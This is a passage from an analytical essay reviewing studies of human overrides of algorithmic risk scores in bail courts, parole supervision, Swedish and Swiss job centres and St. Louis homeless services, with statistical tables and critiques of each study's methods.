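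Angelova and colleagues estimate the cost of this in two ways. If the court had followed the rule's ranking at the judges' existing release rates, there would have been about 300 fewer offences a year, a saving of $2.8 million. If it had released everyone, about 1,950 more people a year would have gone free, with a gain of about $58 million in earnings and government benefits and no increase in the misconduct rate. The second sum is about twenty times the first, so most of the cost of poor judgement in this court seems to have come from holding people needlessly. However, releasing more people at the same misconduct rate would still mean more offences in total.

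Judges who did worse relative to the rule in the earlier half of their cases also tended to do worse in the later half, so the ranking wasn't just luck. If a judge's predicted misconduct rate relative to the rule was one point higher in the first half, it was on average 0.69 points higher in the second (standard error 0.27). The rule wasn't an especially demanding benchmark, since a more complex machine learning model that used the same facts lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than that model.

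An earlier study of New York City had similar results. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases and simulated the releases it would have recommended. According to the summary in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model predicted missed court dates better than the judges did and could have reduced both detention and racial disparities. The New York judges had never seen the model, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges saw the rule's recommendation and could have matched its ranking by following it more closely. The mid-Atlantic results are therefore more direct evidence about overrides.

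### What separates the better judges

An estimated 10% of judges beat the rule and 90% did worse, with a standard error of 6.1 points on each estimate. That is about six of the 62 judges beating the rule, but the true number could be close to zero or as high as thirteen. To learn what the better judges had in common, Angelova and colleagues had to use a looser definition. They called judges "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the rule, and "high-skill" otherwise, so a judge with an 85% probability of doing worse counts as high-skill. The high-skill group still had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the rule's, while the low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points above it. Part of this gap may be luck, because the researchers used the same results to sort the judges.

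The judges' backgrounds explain little of the difference. As with override rates, performance was not clearly related to experience, gender, race, party, a law degree or work as a prosecutor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, with a standard error of 12. But the researchers tested eight characteristics, and even if none mattered, there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one would appear statistically significant.

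The stronger and weaker judges also weighed the facts in the formula in much the same way. Both groups released nearly the same share of defendants at every level of risk, and both were less likely to release people on probation or parole than the score alone would imply. Angelova and colleagues then built a statistical copy of each group, which predicted its release decisions from the facts in the formula. The two copies did about equally well, and slightly worse than the rule. The stronger judges did better than their copy, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This is the best evidence that private information made the difference, because each copy already reflected how its group usually weighed the recorded facts. The result also fits the older argument about noise, since the weaker judges would have done better by applying their own habits consistently.

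It is less clear what the stronger judges noticed. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whom the pretrial officer had flagged as a danger, although those warnings did predict misconduct. But when the researchers added the rest of the report to the copies, each copy's performance changed only slightly. Habits that the researchers could identify accounted for about one point of the weaker group's 3.5-point shortfall. The rest came from decisions that neither the formula's inputs nor the report could explain.

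At the same risk score, the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail, while the stronger judges were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. The stronger judges may therefore have done better partly because treatment or supervision kept some defendants out of trouble, and not only because they predicted risk more accurately. If so, they still improved on the rule, but the lesson for other courts would be to order more supervision, which might bring much of the benefit without any overrides.

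Judges can also be misled by private information from cases unrelated to the defendant before them. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a person arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, the judge's release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower on average, though it had returned to normal by the fourth. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the release rate of the weaker judges dropping by about 12 points in the second shift after the case, with no such drop among the stronger judges. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed, so the extra detentions did not visibly improve accuracy. Averaged over the four shifts, however,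 the difference between weaker and stronger judges is slightly less than twice its standard error, so the evidence that they react differently is only suggestive.

The researchers also asked judges how much weight they gave various facts when deciding whether to require money bail. The stronger judges said they paid less attention to race and other demographic facts, and more to mental health, addiction and ability to pay. Only 28 judges answered, and the differences are about twice their standard errors. The survey results are consistent with the court records but would be weak evidence on their own.

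### Lawful aims that a score leaves out

A judge can look unskilled without having made a mistake if she is pursuing some other aim. She may worry far more about violence than about missed hearings, or think that detention is especially harmful to young people. The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but they could still disagree about which kind of misconduct matters most, or have aims that the law doesn't permit.

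The weaker judges weren't accepting more missed hearings in return for fewer serious crimes. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the rule, compared with 90% originally.

To test the second possibility, Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the rule within groups of defendants, defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. A judge who departed from the rule only by releasing more young people would still rank people by risk within each age group, so she would do as well as the rule among both the young and the old. But in every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the rule. The test could miss an aim that cuts across these groups, such as sparing parents with small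 children. Angelova and colleagues accept that judges with such aims could be said to fall short of their legal mandate, but not to mispredict.

The effect of the unrelated violent cases is harder to explain this way, because a stranger's crime doesn't make any lawful aim more important for four shifts. Consistent aims also don't easily explain why the weaker judges did worse than statistical models of their own decisions, unless those aims depend on facts missing from the records.

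Ashesh Rambachan takes a more general approach in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), which also uses bail decisions in New York City. He asks whether any private information, combined with preferences within certain limits, could justify a judge's choices. Suppose a judge releases one kind of defendant and detains another, and the first kind offends more often than the second could have, even if we assume the worst about the people she detained. If she has no reason to favour the first kind apart from risk, she must have misjudged the risk. Rambachan finds that a substantial share of the judges make such mistakes. This conclusion depends on the researcher's assumptions about which characteristics a judge may have reason to favour.

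The objection is much stronger in sentencing, because a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges who were given risk scores were systematically lenient towards young offenders, whose scores were high largely because of their age. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for lighter punishment, and full compliance with the scores would have lengthened many young people's sentences. Because young people do reoffend more, an evaluation based on reoffending alone would count this leniency as error and overstate the judges' mistakes.

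A similar defence isn't available for race. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override the recommended leniency for black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Her later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the fact that Kentucky judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. It found that recommending leniency raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, independently of the prediction behind the recommendation. One possible explanation is that judges expect less blame if a defendant offends after they have followed official advice.

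The rule was not always fairer than the judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the rule did among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the rule also tended to produce smaller gaps, so the less accurate judges were not trading accuracy for fairness.

### A trial in which the judge did better

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict all this. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in about half of them. The tool uses nine facts, including age, to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula combines the three scores with considerations such as the county's resources and tolerance of risk to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond,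 which requires no deposit.

Showing the judge the score did not significantly change the number of errors or make the judge noticeably better at choosing when to override the score. More surprisingly, the tool alone would have required unnecessary bail much more often than the judge did, and its total error rate for new violent crime would have been significantly higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues got a similarly poor result when they replaced the judge with a large language model. Their data are interim, and they present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

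The simplest explanation is that this was a good judge. Because the trial randomised cases, it can measure one judge's performance fairly well, but adding more of that judge's cases would provide no more information about other judges. If about one judge in ten can beat a rule, as in the mid-Atlantic city, a trial with one judge will sometimes include one who can.

The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city developed its formula from data on its own defendants and updated it several times. The Public Safety Assessment is a general instrument used by many American courts, and it may fit Dane County less well. The decisions weren't quite the same either, because some Dane County defendants paid their cash bail and went home, while others with a signature bond stayed in jail because another authority had asked to hold them.

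The most important difference is probably that the Dane County comparison does not hold the number of releases fixed. In the 943 cases decided without a score, the judge required cash bail for 25% of defendants, whereas the tool recommended it for 36%. When they disagreed, the tool was harsher about twice as often as the judge was.

For violent crime, that gap in numbers could be almost enough to produce the result by itself. About 5% of defendants had a new violent offence on record. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 would commit one if all were given a signature bond. The table shows the best possible case for the tool and the worst for the judge.

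| For every 1,000 defendants | Tool, if it catches every violent offender | Judge, if the judge catches none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bail | 365 | 252 |
| Needless bail | 315 | 252 |
| Missed violent offenders | 0 | 50 |
| Total errors | 315 | 302 |

Assuming 50 defendants would go on to commit violent crimes, even a tool that caught all of them would have made more errors than a judge who caught none. With 57 or more, the judge could in principle do worse. Still, the example shows that a higher error rate for violent crime is very weak evidence about whether the tool can identify dangerous defendants. The tool's recommendation also reflected missed hearings and other crimes.

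This conclusion depends on counting one needless bail order as equal to one missed offender. With those weights, requiring bail reduces expected errors only if the defendant is more likely than not to offend, and few defendants are. In Dane County, 18% missed a hearing and 25% faced allegations of a new crime. If a missed offender were four times as bad as a needless bail order, bail would be worthwhile for anyone with more than a 20% chance of offending, and the tool's harsher recommendations might be sensible. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method lets researchers vary this weight. A county that considers a few nights in jail a serious harm should prefer the judge, but one that mainly fears new crimes would need to see the comparison with different weights.

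The mid-Atlantic result doesn't depend on this choice, because Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with a rule that releases the same number of people. It shows that most judges there chose the wrong people to detain. In Dane County, one judge did better than a tool with a harsher cutoff when the choice of whom to detain and the number detained are judged together. Both findings could be true of the same court. To find out whether the Dane County judge was also better at ranking defendants, one would have to lower the tool's bail rate to 25% and compare again.

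The lack of any benefit from showing the score is less puzzling, because seeing it probably changed few of the judge's decisions. It made the judge only slightly less likely to depart from the tool's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them.

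### How alike judges are

If judges reason alike, one judge's results are a fair guide to those of others. Manchanda and colleagues tested whether judges do reason alike, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, then either recommended release on a personal bond or set a cash amount. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for simple decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases.

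After the researchers set aside decisions that no good tree could explain, trees with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This is less impressive than it sounds, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would be right that often.

When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. Each magistrate seems to follow fairly stable rules, but the rules differ between magistrates, so a defendant's treatment depends heavily on who is on duty. A finding about one judge, in Dane County or elsewhere, may therefore not apply even to another judge in the same court.

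The decisions that no tree could explain made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The researchers read the records of a sample, and every case involved an error in the data, charges in another county that the dataset lacked, or a particular circumstance that the magistrate had mentioned. Some of these are instances of Meehl's broken leg, since a magistrate who knows about a pending charge elsewhere should not ignore it. But the study has no data on what defendants did after release, so it can't show whether these exceptions improved the results. A county could also capture much of this information without relying on discretion, by correcting its records and adding charges from neighbouring counties.

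### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole officers decide how closely to supervise people who have left prison. In Georgia, a risk score from 1 to 10 recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Officers can choose a higher or lower level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people who left Georgia prisons on parole from 2013 to 2015. Powell is a director at the state agency that supervises people on parole. They kept 8,352 people from more than 25,000 records, those whose scores were next to a cutoff (5, 6, 8 or 9), because people on either side of a cutoff should be fairly similar.

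Officers overrode the recommendation for 26% of these people, raising the level for 1,254 and lowering it for 941.

| Officer's decision | People | New arrest within three years | Difference from following the score, after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the score | 6,157 | 62% | – |
| Supervise more closely | 1,254 | 55% | 5 to 8 points lower |
| Supervise less closely | 941 | 63% | No significant difference |

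Taken at face value, the results show that overrides to closer supervision reduced new arrests, and overrides to lighter supervision saved officers' time without visible harm. However, the estimates for lighter supervision do not rule out a small increase in arrests, of between one and four percentage points depending on the adjustments.

Assamidanov and Powell's main calculation compares parolees whose level an officer changed with parolees whose level stayed the same. This is a weakness because officers didn't pick at random whose level to change. Assamidanov and Powell say that the agency assigned officers to parolees at random, which would make one officer's caseload comparable with another's. It would therefore be safer to compare the entire caseloads of officers who often raise the level with those of officers who rarely do.

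Assamidanov and Powell reply that any bias should work against their finding, because officers tended to raise supervision for people with violent convictions, whom they presumably considered more dangerous, yet those people had fewer new arrests. The study's figures make this less convincing. The people whom officers moved up had more past arrests for violence than those whose level stayed the same (an average of 1.3 against 0.9), but fewer for drugs (1.3 against 1.9) and property crime (1.9 against 2.2). They were also about a year older. The study counts any new felony or misdemeanour arrest, so people with fewer drug and property arrests might well have had fewer new arrests under any level of supervision. Controlling for criminal history reduced the estimated benefit from 8 points to 6, and differences that the records don't capture could account for more of it.

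If closer supervision prevents crime among parolees in general, even an officer who moved people up at random would seem to have good judgement. Officers moved about 300 more people up than down, which takes staff time. The agency could have used that time to lower a cutoff instead, for example by giving high supervision to some people with a score of 5. The study doesn't compare the officers' choices with such a rule, so it doesn't show whether officers picked the right people or simply supervised more people closely.

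The two results together are more favourable to the officers than either is alone. If extra supervision helped everyone equally, reducing it should have led to more arrests among the 941 people whom officers moved down, but no clear increase appeared. One explanation is that officers could tell who would benefit from supervision and who would manage without it. Georgia's score could not have made that distinction, because it estimates only the chance of a new arrest.

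## Job centres: who gets help finding work

Georgia's parole officers may have been able to tell who would benefit from closer supervision, but the study could not check this directly. Job centres allow a better test, because researchers can follow large numbers of people into work. In the working paper *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) examined 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service about people who became unemployed in 2022. The caseworkers decided whether each person should look for work alone or join a programme, such as job-search coaching, vocational training or language classes.

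Jobseekers register online and book a remote meeting, and the system assigns the caseworker. Rambjer found no sign that some caseworkers were assigned different kinds of jobseekers than others. Private firms do the coaching and a separate unit checks that people are applying for jobs, so caseworkers affect the results almost entirely through this one decision. The sample excludes people under 25, many who had previously been long-term unemployed, and people who used local offices, who generally had weaker prospects.

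### The score and its cut-offs

The agency's tool estimates how likely someone is to find work without help within six months. It uses 26 facts, including age, education, country of birth, disability, the job the person wants, earlier spells of unemployment, and the median income and unemployment rate in the person's postcode area. It adds the predicted chance of full-time work to the predicted chance of part-time work, which gives a score between 0 and 1 that is not a probability. Because the agency had little data on individuals, the score depends heavily on the postcode and distinguishes poorly between people who live in the same area.

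In the agency's test, the tool classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, which is about a quarter fewer errors. Some of the remaining errors may be due to incomplete records. Staff who checked files by hand found that 20% to 25% of the files mentioned a job or a full-time course that was missing from the database. The agency introduced a more accurate tool (74.9%) in April 2023, but Rambjer's results concern the old one.

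The tool recommended intensive support, which includes training and language classes, for anyone who scored below 0.2. It recommended that everyone else look for work on their own during their first 180 days of unemployment (250 days until early September 2022). After that, it recommended coaching for those who scored below a cut-off, which rose the longer they had been out of work.

Caseworkers saw the tool's recommendation but not the score. They could move people freely between searching alone and intensive support, but they needed a committee's approval to give someone coaching that the tool had not recommended. The table shows their decisions for a slightly larger version of the sample.

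| Tool's recommendation | Caseworker chose searching alone | Caseworker chose coaching | Caseworker chose intensive support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search alone | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Coaching | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Rambjer counts a decision as an override only if it moves a person from searching alone to any programme, or the reverse. By that definition, caseworkers overrode the tool in 13.5% of cases, and about three in five overrides added a programme. Some of these were escalations, because Rambjer counts sending someone to a local office for an in-person assessment as a programme.

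Caseworkers rejected more than half of the recommendations to put someone on a programme, but only 9% of the recommendations to let someone search for work alone. In borderline cases the recommendation seems to have made no difference. The share of people whom caseworkers left to search alone rose smoothly with the score and didn't jump where the recommendation changed. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, release rates did jump at the equivalent point.

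### When ranking by risk is the best rule

The tool ranks people by need. Swedish policy gives priority to people who are, or may become, long-term unemployed, but the agency is also supposed to get more people into work, which depends on benefit. Rambjer combines the two aims in a formula for the value of putting a person on a programme:

value = α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)(y₁ − y₀)

Here y₀ is the person's chance of finding work without the programme and y₁ is the chance with it, so 1 − y₀ measures need and y₁ − y₀ measures benefit. The weight α runs from 0, for a policymaker who cares only about benefit, to 1, for one who cares only about need. If the programme has places for one person in ten, the best policy is to choose the 10% of people with the highest values.

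In a bail court, ranking people by risk usually also ranks them by benefit, because detention prevents offences by anyone and so prevents the most among the people most likely to offend. But a training course might do little for people with the worst job prospects and a lot for people in the middle. Earlier studies generally found larger benefits for people at higher risk of staying unemployed, but Rambjer notes that many of them compared only broad groups, such as people above and below the median.

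If benefit never increases as people's own prospects (y₀) improve, ranking by risk maximises the total value whatever α is. For a fixed α, ranking by risk also remains best if benefit rises by less than α ÷ (1 − α) points for each one-point rise in y₀, because the need term falls by α points. Rambjer's claim that ranking by risk is best only when benefit never increases is therefore too strict when α is fixed.

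| | Chance of a job alone | Chance with the programme | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sara | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Erik | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

Erik's chance of finding work on his own is 30 points higher than Sara's, and his benefit is 10 points higher, a third of that difference. Sara should therefore get the place if α ÷ (1 − α) is more than one third, which is true when α is above 0.25. A policymaker with a lower α should choose Erik, and a caseworker who chose him would be right to override a tool even if it had predicted both their chances perfectly.

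Nobody has set an official value for α, so an evaluator who found that overrides helped one aim and hurt the other could not say whether they were worthwhile. Rambjer concludes that overrides hurt both aims, and if that is correct, the answer doesn't depend on the weight.

### How the caseworkers compared with the rule

Rambjer tests how well help is targeted at need by looking at the people left to search alone. If caseworkers can tell who will manage without help, many of the people they leave alone should find jobs. Of the people caseworkers left alone, 56.5% got full-time work within six months, compared with an estimated 56.6% if caseworkers had always followed the tool. The caseworkers should have had a higher success rate than the tool because they were choosier, leaving only 87.4% of people to search alone when the tool would have left 91%.

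To compare them at equal rates, Rambjer used the method that Angelova and colleagues applied to bail judges, extrapolating to a caseworker who leaves everyone to search alone. The table shows the average results.

| Who chooses the people left to search alone | Their employment rate, compared with a random choice |
| --- | --- |
| The score, with a single cut-off | 2.8 points higher |
| The rule as the agency used it | 1.8 points higher |
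| The caseworkers | 0.5 points higher |

The caseworkers' result was 1.3 points worse than the rule's. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the rule, although about 71% beat a random choice. (One sentence in the paper puts the caseworkers half a point below random, but the paper's table and the other two gaps indicate that they did slightly better than random.) Most caseworkers apparently had some knowledge of who needed help, but choosing by a rather weak score worked better.

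The agency's cut-off reduced accuracy by 1.0 point, almost as much as the caseworkers did. Because the cut-off depended on time out of work, it moved help from people with poor prospects who had just lost their jobs to people with better scores who had been looking for longer. The choice may still have been reasonable, since an agency might want to help those who have waited longest.

The 1.3-point gap relies on fitting a straight line to the caseworkers' results. The caseworkers left between 71% and 97% of people to search alone, so the line doesn't have to extend far. But when Rambjer dropped the line and assumed the best and the worst about everyone on a programme, the range was wide enough to include the caseworkers' own average. A similar check had supported the original result in the bail court. Rambjer's standard errors for the gaps round to zero, which probably understates the uncertainty.

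The agency's data also don't record the final decision, so Rambjer mostly infers it from whether a person started a programme within three months. Someone who found a job before their course began therefore counts as left to search alone, which probably makes the caseworkers look slightly better than they were.

Rambjer estimates the effect of overrides on total employment by comparing caseworkers who override often with those who seldom do. Hoffman and colleagues used the same design for hiring managers, but here the caseworkers get comparable jobseekers. Going from no overrides to the average rate of 13.5% lowered full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points. That is about ten fewer people finding full-time work for every 100 whose recommendation a caseworker overrode (standard error about 4).

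Rambjer estimated a loss of about 0.7 points at twelve months, using data on fewer than half the cases. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of two points to a gain of just under one. Earnings over the twelve months were about 3% lower, but that estimate is only just statistically significant. In the version in her doctoral thesis, Rambjer also finds that overrides reduced both targeting accuracy and overall employment, according to Uppsala University's *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026).

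Measuring results at six months puts training courses at a disadvantage, because people look for work less while they are on one. When Rambjer excluded those who were on a programme at the six-month mark, the estimated loss shrank slightly but did not disappear. She also found that most of the loss came from whom the caseworkers chose for programmes, not from the larger number of places they gave out. However, some courses may take more than a year to show benefits, and a caseworker who chose those courses well would appear to do badly in this study.

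The study also cannot show which overrides caused the harm. The estimates suggest that adding a programme reduced six-month employment and that removing one increased it, but neither estimate is statistically significant. They are not strong enough to support Rambjer's conclusion that caseworkers tended to put people on programmes that made them less likely to find work.

The caseworkers who beat the rule on need overrode it slightly less often than the others (12.2% of cases compared with 13.9%). Their clients were also more likely to be in full-time work after six months (42.7% compared with 37.5%). Some of that difference follows from how Rambjer sorted the caseworkers, since people searching alone make up nearly nine-tenths of all clients. The two groups of caseworkers had similar experience and pay. An earlier Swedish study, *What makes a good caseworker?* (Cederlöf, 2021), found sizeable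 differences in how well caseworkers' clients did. Caseworkers with two years' experience outperformed newer ones, but cognitive ability made no difference.

### The reasons caseworkers gave

When caseworkers overrode a recommendation for coaching, they had to record why. Most typed explanations, and Rambjer read and classified them all. The table covers people whom the tool recommended for coaching but a caseworker left to search alone. It compares their six-month employment rate with 55.6%, the estimated average if everyone in the study had searched alone.

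| Recorded reason | People | Employment compared with average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a job or will soon start one | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Likely to find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already has help from a body run by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the coaching | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

A job that starts next month is very close to the broken leg in Meehl's example. But acting on it takes little judgement, and the agency could add it to the score, since one of the 11 standard questions for jobseekers already covers whether they expect to get a job or start studying within three months. The 1,440 people in the table outside this group did about 11 points worse than average.

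Many of these decisions involved little discretion. The agency's guidelines made people ineligible for a programme if they had a job starting within 90 days, sat on a company's board or were already getting help from elsewhere. Nearly three-quarters of the people in the table fall into one of these groups, and for them the caseworker was mostly applying one rule in place of another. The results for board members may also look worse than they are, because Rambjer measures employment from payroll taxes and might miss people who live off their own business.

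The best test of caseworkers' predictions is the group of 502 people they thought likely to find work, about 62% of whom did. Rambjer takes this as evidence that caseworkers can predict fairly well and must therefore have had other aims when they departed from the ranking by need. However, another table in her paper lists only 69 overrides made because the caseworker thought the client likely to find work. In that table, the employment rate was 56% among clients of the caseworkers who beat the rule and 35% among clients of the rest. The caseworkers' skill at prediction remains uncertain until someone reconciles the two tables.

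Only about 24% of the people who declined coaching found full-time work. A caseworker could insist that they attend, and a person who still refused risked losing benefits. Judged by need alone, excusing them was a mistake, since hardly anyone in the study had worse prospects. It may still have been the right decision, because coaching might do little for someone who doesn't want it, but nobody knows how these people would have fared if caseworkers had made them attend. These cases do show how an official can learn something true in a meeting, here that a client is unwilling, and respond in a way that moves help away from people in need.

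### Natives and immigrants

The tool recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Caseworkers narrowed the gap, mainly by putting more people born in Sweden on programmes. They placed 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of people born in Sweden.

Rambjer considers the tool biased towards immigrants. By her standard, how often a group gets programme places should be inversely proportional to its average chance of finding work without help. If one group has a 60% chance and another a 40% chance, the second should get places one and a half times as often. The tool's recommendations differed between the groups by much more than this standard allows, and a gap of about 7 points remained after she adjusted for the groups' different prospects.

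But even a perfect ranking by need can fail this standard. Suppose each person has either a 20% or a 60% chance of finding work, and a rule correctly gives a place to everyone with a 20% chance.

| | Share with a 20% chance, who all get places | Average chance of finding work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 10% | 56% |
| Group B | 20% | 52% |

Group B gets places twice as often as group A, although under Rambjer's standard it should get them only 1.08 times as often. This can happen without any error in the rule, because places go to the people with the worst job prospects, and the groups' shares of those people can differ greatly even when their averages are close. The gap in recommendations therefore doesn't prove that the Swedish tool overestimates how much harder it is for immigrants to find work, though it may well do so, particularly as it relies so much on postcodes.

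The overrides that narrowed the gap also seem to have reduced employment. At the average override rate, six-month employment among natives was about 1.6 points lower than with no overrides. For immigrants, the estimated drop was 0.9 points, which is not statistically significant. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that overrides harmed natives more, although Rambjer describes employment among immigrants as unaffected. It is also unclear which group the tool favoured, since a programme is an obligation as well as a service. If the programmes did as little for employment as these results suggest, a recommendation to join one was little advantage.

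### Evidence from Switzerland and Germany

The Swedish tool predicted only risk, so the caseworkers had a chance to do better by judging who would benefit. In an older Swiss study, *What is the value added by caseworkers?* (2005), Lechner and Smith compared caseworkers with statistical rules that aimed at benefit. Caseworkers had assigned unemployed people to different programmes in 1998, and the employment rate afterwards was about the same as if they had assigned them at random. Rules based on the participants' recorded characteristics would have done substantially better, even with limited places on each programme.

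Lechner and Smith studied which programme each person should get, whereas Rambjer studied whether a person should get one at all. Lechner and Smith also simulated their rules, with no caseworker overriding them. Still, the two studies agree on whether caseworkers can tell who would gain from a course, which is where discretion had most to offer. If Swiss caseworkers could tell, their allocations should have done better than random allocation, and they didn't.

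In *Statistical Assistance for Programme Selection*, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2006) evaluated a later Swiss pilot, a randomised trial in which only some caseworkers received a statistical tool for choosing programmes. According to Rambjer's summary, the caseworkers largely ignored the tool, and employment did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial therefore showed that an agency can't expect much from just giving caseworkers advice, but it left open whether the advice was sound.

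*Predicting re-employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023), a German study, compared a machine learning model's predictions with those of caseworkers and of the unemployed people themselves. Rambjer reports that the study supports the value of the model's predictions but doesn't account for how caseworkers' own decisions affect the outcomes. For example, if a caseworker correctly predicts that a client will struggle and arranges intensive help that gets the client into work, the caseworker's prediction counts as wrong.

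Caseworkers can predict better than a model. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers, who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. After the first meeting, caseworkers rated things such as the person's motivation and the quality of their applications, and predicted how long the person would be unemployed. A model made its own prediction using about 250 variables from these ratings and administrative records. The caseworkers' predictions explained 3.3% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, and the model's explained less than 1%.

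The caseworkers did slightly better than the model, but the model was poor. It had looked much better on the data the canton used to build it. The canton had collected only five months of data, so many people in it were still unemployed, and the designers had to fill in the missing durations from older records that lacked the caseworkers' ratings. Formulas did well in the older comparisons, but that does not guarantee that any particular formula will, so an agency has to check its own on new cases.

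Caseworkers saw the model's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their clients. The canton wanted caseworkers to spend more time on people at risk of long-term unemployment. Instead, the caseworkers became more likely to arrange an early second meeting with people predicted to be unemployed for less than about three months. Those people found work sooner than similar people whose prediction the caseworker hadn't seen, and did not earn less afterwards.

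Arni and Körtner doubt that this was what Lipsky called creaming, although it looks similar. Without a prediction from the model, caseworkers did not arrange more early meetings with the people they expected to find work quickly. The researchers suggest that caseworkers feared blame. If a client stays unemployed for a year, a supervisor usually can't tell whether the caseworker was idle or the client was hard to place. But if the model predicted two months, the caseworker has to explain the delay. The extra meetings were most common when the caseworker also expected a short spell, which fits this account, since the target then seemed achievable. However, the experiment did not vary what supervisors could see, so it did not test this explanation directly.

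In Fribourg, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to how long people stayed unemployed, so people with short predictions were not much more employable than anyone else. They did better because their caseworkers saw the short predictions and met with them sooner. The result therefore doesn't show that people with good prospects benefit most from meetings. If the model had mistakenly given short predictions to the people most in need, caseworkers might have given them the extra help instead.

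## Homeless services: who gets longer-term housing

The job centre studies found little sign that caseworkers can tell who would gain from a programme. Research on homeless services in St. Louis, Missouri, is more favourable to caseworkers, although the evidence is less direct. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, examined where caseworkers placed households that first entered the homeless system between 2007 and 2014.

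The main choice was between emergency shelter and transitional housing. Shelters take people who have nowhere else to go, usually for a short time. Transitional housing offers up to 24 months in shared accommodation, with a case manager who arranges help for problems such as mental illness or addiction. It costs more than shelter and has fewer places. The two other services were rapid rehousing, which helps with rent for up to 24 months, and prevention, which gives short-term help to households about to lose their homes.

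Caseworkers had no formula to follow. Federal guidelines required them to put the most vulnerable households first, but their agencies' funding depended partly on how few households returned to homeless services. The guidelines therefore prioritized need, while the funding rewarded something closer to how much households benefited from the help they got, and these aims can conflict.

Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, used the same records to measure how many households asked for help again within two years of leaving, whether or not they received it.

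| First service | Households | Came back within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency shelter | 4,431 | 43% |
| Transitional housing | 2,449 | 34% |
| Rapid rehousing | 844 | 40% |
| Prevention | 6,216 | 14% |

Caseworkers did not choose households at random, so the gap of 9 percentage points between shelter and transitional housing does not measure how much transitional housing helped. Kube and colleagues therefore trained a model of many small decision trees to predict each household's chance of returning after each service. Their figures imply that transitional housing lowered that chance by only about 4 points on average compared with a shelter. For about one household in five, the model predicted that transitional housing would do worse than a shelter. If those predictions are roughly right, the choice of which households get transitional housing matters a good deal.

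### A rule recovered from past decisions

There was no official rule, so Pokharel and colleagues inferred one from what caseworkers usually did. They started from Lipsky's idea that overworked officials handle most cases with simple shortcuts, and assumed that caseworkers save their judgement for the rest. To find the shortcuts, they fitted a decision tree for each service, with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions drawn from 34 recorded facts. For example, the tree for transitional housing selected households headed by a man with a monthly income of no more than $666.50 who was under 23 or had already called the homeless hotline. It also selected households headed by a woman under 19.

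These trees predicted the caseworkers' choices fairly well. Given one household that went into transitional housing and one that didn't, the best tree ranked the first higher about 88% of the time, compared with 77% for shelters. A much larger model using the same facts reached 94% for transitional housing and 95% for shelters.

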